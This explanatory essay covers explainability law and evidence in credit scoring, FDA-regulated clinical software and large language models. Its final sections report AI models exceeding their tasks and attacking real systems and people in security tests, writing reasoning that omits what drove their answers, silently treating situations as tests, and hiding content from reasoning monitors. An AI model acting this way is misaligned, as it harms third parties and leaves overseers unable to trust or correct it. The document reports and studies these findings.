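Let x be the applicant's true facts and x̃ the facts on record. p(x) is the true chance that someone with facts x will pay, p̂ is the model's estimate of that chance, and τ is the company's cutoff. To overturn a refusal, the applicant needs evidence that the two decisions differ in her own case.

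Explanations usually provide weaker evidence. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €1,999 a month and tells her in its notice that it would have accepted her at €2,000. She objects that one euro should not matter. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake might be accepting her at €2,000.

LIME has a similar limit. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, which makes little sense. The model is then probably wrong about her case or similar ones, but the lender can still be right to refuse her. If her true chance of repaying is 40%, the model's estimate is 30% and the cutoff is 50%, the lender should refuse her on either figure.

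Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an applicant's intuition conflicts with an explanation from counterfactuals, LIME or Anchors, the conflict shows only that the model has an error somewhere near the applicant's case, even if the intuition is right. They expect the same of other explanation methods but have not proved it. Most models have errors somewhere, so a company can accept that its model does too and still stand by its refusal. This also limits the CJEU's suggestion, because an applicant can know exactly what would have changed the result and still have no evidence that it was wrong.

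### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a company to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is a mistake in the recorded facts. If the applicant in the earlier example has a receipt showing that she never owed the €84, the notice proves that she should have scored 63 and passed. To reject this, the company would have to question its own model. A counterfactual is therefore more useful for contesting a decision when the applicant can also see her data, which Article 15 lets her do. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people try a limited number of alternative inputs themselves.

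The applicant may also have relevant information that the model has no input for, such as a new permanent job. Article 22 gives her the right to express her point of view, which Freiesleben and colleagues read as a right to submit such evidence. Since the model can't process this evidence, an employee must judge how much difference it makes.

The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. A company's final model depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. Suppose the company trains ten models in the same way, and they are about equally accurate, but six refuse the applicant and four accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least four of the ten models get her case wrong, and the company has no good reason to trust the one it happened to use. If all ten refuse her, she learns little, because they may share the same mistake.

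Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence, partly because companies should minimise errors under Recital 71. That reading is plausible for wrong data and additional information, but more doubtful for the ten models, because the CJEU asked for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" and nine of the models were not used to make the decision.

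They acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive and expose company secrets, but question whether a company should automate a decision at all if it can't support a real challenge to it. For a €10 phone contract, the alternative may be paying staff to assess every customer or accepting more unpaid bills, and customers would bear much of the cost either way. Letting people correct their data and add evidence is cheap enough to require even for these contracts, because staff review only contested cases. Training and checking ten models is easier to justify for a mortgage.

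## Clinical software that must show its reasoning or be regulated as a device

European law requires a credit agency to explain its scores, but American law lets the developers of some clinical software choose between showing the basis for its advice and having it regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A developer that can't or won't allow this may still sell the software, but will usually have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first that it is safe and works.

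### The four conditions

Software is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
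4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Software can be exempted for explaining its reasoning only if it already meets the first three criteria. A program that analyzes X-rays is still a device however well it explains its results, and so is an app that recommends treatments directly to patients.

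The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes how a developer can meet the fourth condition. The developer should state who the software is for, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. Much of this is evidence about how people built and tested the software, which Kroll thinks regulators should ask for.

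### A kidney tool and a mammogram tool

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It compares the diagnosis, test results and personal details in the patient's record with published practice guidelines. It names the guidelines and shows how the patient matches the criteria for each option, so a doctor who doubts a suggestion can check it against the guideline.

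Another example is software that suggests what to do after a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. It uses the radiologist's written report and the patient's record, not the image, so it meets the first condition. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the developer discloses the software's purpose and intended users and summarizes its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't tell exactly which information it considers, whether the training cases resemble her own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

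The developer could supply all of this without giving up machine learning. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the guidance silent on AI, but the guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer may describe. The developer might attach Shapley values to each recommendation. A doctor can check a guideline, but if she learns from Shapley values that breast density counted most, she still can't check whether it should have. The guidance also sets no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be to the model.

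The exemption favours software that applies established medical knowledge. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A model that finds a new warning sign in patients' records would be unlikely to qualify, even if its developer explained it fully.

### The FDA's 2022 reading and its 2026 revision

The FDA at first read the exemption narrowly. Under its *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a list of treatment options met the third condition, but a specific diagnosis, a treatment plan for one patient or an urgent alarm did not. Developers therefore had a reason to list several options even when only one made medical sense. Gonzalez and Newberger add in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the 2022 guidance excluded risk scores for specific diseases from the exemption,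 and that its disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet".

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this policy. It still holds that software giving a single specific output fails the third condition, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program no longer needs FDA review to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device, because the doctor may not have time to review its reasoning.

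Covington points out that the FDA has not defined when a single option is clinically appropriate or when a decision is urgent. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency could withdraw the concession, since it changed its enforcement and not its interpretation.

The FDA now also accepts less detailed explanations. It lets developers summarise their general approach and advises them not to overload clinicians with information. This makes the exemption easier to get for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. Doctors are more likely to read a short explanation, but it gives them less to check.

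### Clearance on evidence of performance

Software that reads medical images must be regulated as a device. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96% of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list had taken this route. The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) was about $26,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, but testing and paperwork usually cost far more.

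IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI medical devices had grown to 1,614 by 4 September 2026, 76% of them for radiology. A year earlier it had 1,451, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Many of these products use neural networks whose individual outputs nobody can fully explain.

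The main trial of LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, is an example of performance evidence. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist checking it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Before it began, they set targets of detecting 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clearing 82.5% of the others. Among 819 patients, the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. These targets apply to patients as a group, so a system could meet them while missing up to 15% of those with more than mild disease, and regulators couldn't tell from the targets which patients it would miss.

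Much of the public evidence is weaker. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not state the study design, and only six reported results from a randomised trial. The FDA sees more evidence than it publishes, but a hospital choosing a product may lack both an explanation of how the product works and good evidence that it is effective.

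As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August it published a discussion paper. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA's paper considers testing such products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Developers would run standard tests of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results with clinicians or real patient data. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz objects that developers need requirements to decide what counts as passing, but the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write them for a product whose outputs vary.

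### Updates agreed in advance

Clearance applies to a specific version of a device, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This works poorly for neural networks, because retraining one on new data can change every weight. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review planned updates together with the original product. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in 2024.

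A plan has three parts: a list of the changes the developer intends to make; the methods for collecting data, retraining the software and testing each new version; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The developer can then release updates that follow the plan without another review, but any other significant change needs one.

Suppose a company sells software that finds cancer in mammograms and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan allows retraining on images from that scanner. Each new version must analyse 400 mammograms with known cancers that the developers have never used for training. If s is the share of cancers it finds, the company may release it only if

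`s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / 400) > 0.85`

The left side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for s. A version that finds 356 cancers (89.0%) passes because its lower limit is 85.9%. A version that finds 350 (87.5%) fails because its lower limit is 84.3%, so its true rate could plausibly be below 85%. A real plan would also limit false alarms, because otherwise a program could pass by calling every image cancerous.

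The plan must also limit how many times the company may try. A version whose true rate is exactly 85% has about a 3.7% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 53%.

A plan makes average performance predictable across updates, but not individual results. Two versions can each miss 44 of the 400 cancers without missing the same ones, so radiologists who have learned where the old version makes mistakes may have to learn this again for the new one.

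### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial shows what patients could lose if regulators allowed only software that explains its reasoning. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

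The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
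| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the lighter workload could shorten waits elsewhere.

The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

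Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early will help some of these women, but others may receive treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell which women were helped and which were treated unnecessarily.

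The software gave radiologists a partial explanation by marking where to look on an image, though not what the network detected there. A radiologist can examine the marked spot and disagree. A low risk score comes with nothing similar to check, yet the trial saved work by having only one radiologist, instead of two, read images with low scores. A law that required clinicians to be able to review the basis of every output might allow the marks but forbid using the scores to decide how many radiologists read an image. The trial tested the marks and the scores together, so nobody knows how many of the extra cancers found depended on each.

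The Cures Act does not impose this loss, because a developer can seek clearance instead. The House of Lords committee's proposal to keep unexplained systems off the market could have imposed it, unless an interpretable model could perform as well as the network.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for advice will judge it for themselves. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with severe breathing problems and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models advising the clinicians were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The models' advice was explained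 with heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 |
| Normal AI with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably protect the clinicians. Some of the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

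More detailed explanations may not help much either. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues gave 116 dermatologists an AI that named the features it had found in a mole, in dermatologists' terms, and showed where they were. The doctors' accuracy was about 72% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73% with the explanation, no clear difference. The explanation did make them more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI.

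Trust in software is harmful when its advice is wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong advice with a brief, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse than having no advice. The FDA's preference for short explanations that avoid overload could therefore do harm, although one experiment with imaginary patients can't establish how much.

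Even specialists who can see all the evidence may defer to a computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from about 82% to 46%. The FDA recognises this tendency, called automation bias, and stresses that it increases under time pressure, though the radiologists in this study were not handling emergencies.

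None of these experiments followed real patients, and the researchers made wrong advice much more common than it would be with a good product. Even so, the results give regulators little reason to treat an explanation as a substitute for testing the software. Doctors' and hospitals' organisations made a related argument to the FDA, saying that developers of generative AI devices should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

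### London's case for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never required an explanation of why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. They rely on trials showing that patients who take the drug do better. London thinks it would be inconsistent to reject an accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it.

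London adds that medical explanations are often wrong, so preferring treatments that make sense can harm patients. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. London wants regulators to require careful testing of a system's accuracy and to restrict its use to the tasks for which developers have tested it.

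The comparison with drugs is weaker if a test result doesn't stay valid from one hospital to another. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a neural network may rely on details of the images that change with the scanner. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. In one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in the other only about 1% did. A program that only recognised the hospital would have ranked a random pneumonia X-ray above a random healthy one about 86% of the time. The network did so 93% of the time at those two hospital systems, but only 82% of the time at a third, where recognising the hospital didn't help.

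Readable models can reveal dangerous errors before anyone gets hurt. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, so the rule would have improved the model's accuracy on old records. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The developers noticed the rule because they could read it, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same rule without their noticing.

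But a simple formula can also fail unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program used a form of logistic regression, normally an interpretable method, but Epic kept the details private. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its predictions with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Under the current guidance, sepsis alarms are devices because they support urgent decisions.

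London can reply that these failures call for better testing, at more hospitals and after every change of equipment. In breast screening, however, the most important result comes late. If a scanner upgrade made a network miss cancers, the extra interval cancers might take two years to appear. Hospitals can get an earlier warning by monitoring the network's scores. If it normally sends 70 of every 1,000 mammograms to a second reader and the number suddenly drops to 50, a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Hospitals can also have a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-scoring mammograms, though this reduces the amount of work the network saves. A regulator could require both checks for any network, even if no one could explain its scores.

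## Whether large language models can be predicted or explained

A network that reads mammograms gives each image a score, so a hospital can at least watch the scores for drift. A large language model (LLM) produces text of any length on almost any subject, writing it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent built on an LLM also runs programs and sends messages.

### Reproducing an answer

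To choose the next token, the network first calculates a score s for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting called the temperature, T:

`probability of token i = e^(s_i / T) / (sum of e^(s_j / T) over all tokens j)`

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring token's probability approaches 100%. Chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero and choose tokens randomly according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling need not be a problem for regulators, because a company can record the starting point of its random numbers and replay the same choices.

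Choosing tokens at temperature zero involves no randomness, yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that LLM services still give varying answers to the same question. This happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with demand. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers, which slightly alters the result because of rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, that slight change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer is then generated from different text.

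Many engineers had thought language models gave different answers to the same prompt because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the lab's conclusion that the main reason is varying load on the servers, and that this affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips.

In 2025 the lab asked Qwen3, a Chinese model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers rewrote the parts of the program that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, or by about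 60%. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%.

Changing the hardware can bring the variation back. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different graphics chips. An investigator who wants to replay a harmful conversation would therefore need the right type of chip as well as the weights, the full prompt and the settings. A rule requiring all this is feasible, and would raise the computing bill by perhaps a third to slightly over a half. It would help courts after the event, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the model's answer beforehand.

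### Forecasting average error and rare behaviour

Developers can forecast one thing about an LLM very well before they train it, which is its average error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

`L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28`

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L, the loss, is higher when the model gives less probability, on average, to the token that actually comes next. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, L is about 1.94, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 14%. Doubling both numbers lowers L to 1.89, which raises that probability to 15%. OpenAI used a similar formula to accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

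But a user can't tell from a loss of 1.89 whether the model will get her tax question right. Performance on particular tasks can even get worse as models get larger. In one test, models must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4, which got nearly every question right.

Harmful behaviour is harder to forecast because a model may show it once in a million conversations, and developers test far fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability that the model will give a specified bad answer to each test question. If the bad answer is an exact text, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens to measure a one-in-a-billion chance without asking the question a billion times. They then look only at the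 highest probabilities, which rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows.

If 10^(−k) is the highest probability in a set of questions, k shrinks by about the same proportion each time the set becomes ten times larger. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

| Questions | k | Highest probability of the bad answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million | Measured |
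| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A company that asked each of its 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a million questions from users probably include one that gets the bad answer about once in 60 tries. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, and most were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method doesn't identify which question is dangerous. It also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, and people who want the bad answer will look for questions that don't.

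How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. Yet all four happened in tests built by the same partner, where the models had been told they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

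Claude Mythos 5 did much worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. Even with the model and the task fixed, nobody could have predicted which nine runs would go beyond the task. With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

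*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests training a second program on a model's past results to forecast whether the model will succeed at each request. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 90% of tax questions correctly, and the second program can split the questions into two equal groups, with the chatbot answering 99% correctly in the easier group. It must then answer 81% correctly in the harder group, so the company can let the chatbot handle the easier questions and send the rest to an accountant. This gives users much of what they want from predictability without requiring anyone to understand the chatbot. It works only while the questions stay similar to those the second program was trained on.

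### Proofs about transformers

LLMs are transformers, and verification tools can handle only very small transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for 151 of them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), but these models had one layer and only picked the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network finds the largest number, and the shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy than the networks really had. An LLM with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, which is too many to try, and nobody yet understands LLMs well enough to write a shorter proof.

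Cryptographers can prove which weights a full-size language model used to produce an answer, but not how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a set of weights and then prove that each answer came from them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip. At that rate, a 500-word answer would take roughly six seconds. The overhead is 70 to 95 times the normal work, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, so an answer that costs a cent to produce might cost 70 to 95 cents to prove.

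Proof of which model produced an answer could solve a problem that European courts face with credit scores, since a company could no longer show inspectors one model and use another on customers. A court might ask for such a proof in a few disputed cases, which would cost almost nothing. But the proof would not show whether the answer is true or safe.

### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published the most detailed explanations so far of how an LLM produces particular answers. Each explanation used an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to a single prompt.

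The researchers first train a substitute for part of the network, with about 30 million "features" in place of the original neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a single prompt, the researchers then hold fixed how the model moves information between words, so that the features' effects on one another simply add up. This lets them calculate how much each feature contributed to the next, delete the weak links and examine the rest.

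When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph links "Dallas" to "Texas", then "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The researchers checked this on the real model by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. A post-hoc explanation that passes such a test is much stronger evidence than one that only sounds right.

The researchers said they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyze. The substitute picked the same next token as the real model only about half the time, so the graphs need extra terms to represent its errors. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

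Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains attention in one case. Researchers gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm and a feature for refusing together drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. This could help a regulator understand how a model withholds information, although the researchers chose short questions because they made the behaviour easy to measure.

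Explanations of networks also need to be compared with what chance would produce. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis falsely identified regions of its brain as responding to human emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods produce equally plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. An inspector could start by asking a developer to run its explanation method on an untrained copy of the model.

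### The retreat from complete explanation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of building a kind of MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but that this has proved difficult. It now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and finding out what caused it.

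Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now saw interpretability research as one useful tool among several.

One of the newer tools puts the numbers inside a model into words instead of trying to follow each step of its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the numbers at a given moment and another copy to recover them from the description. A more accurate recovery means that the description must have captured more of the information in the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the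 model was treating a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. Training rewards only the recovery of the numbers, so a description can contain a false sentence and still score well. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Dean Ball had used that idea to argue against explainability rules. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimates that about 90% of these outputs in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project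 he worked on could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a job.

A reply by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes another encouraging result from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, so most of the activity at any moment hardly matters. But testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether this holds for their secret designs. Even if it does, a regulator might know that a particular neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but not what millions of neurons will do together when someone asks for legal advice.

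### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

The reasoning that current models write out before they answer may not describe what produced the answer, though it seems the easiest explanation for a regulator to require. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

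In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. If a model refused someone credit because of a fact it was forbidden to use, the applicant would therefore probably not find that fact in the model's reasoning.

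Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a problem is too hard to solve without it, because the text then has to contain some of the real work. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, which AISI measured by having models answer mathematics problems with no written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

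Other developers' results agree. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 solves many more problems than earlier Claude models without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's results, concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

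A model's written reasoning can also be complete and still give a bad excuse for what the model did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, on grounds that didn't support that conclusion. It also attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that Mythos 5 had honestly misunderstood the situation. Models from other companies gave similar results.

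### Models built to be readable

Rudin would instead build an interpretable model from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a small scale by training transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks in computer code. One task is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons near the start of the network detect a quotation mark and its type. Much later, an attention step finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the current position, and the model outputs the matching mark. This small part still did the task when the researchers removed everything else from the network. Such mechanisms were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than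 in equally good ordinary ones.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues also could not keep their models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Better methods may reduce the computing needed, but a rule requiring sparse models today would in practice ban capable LLMs.

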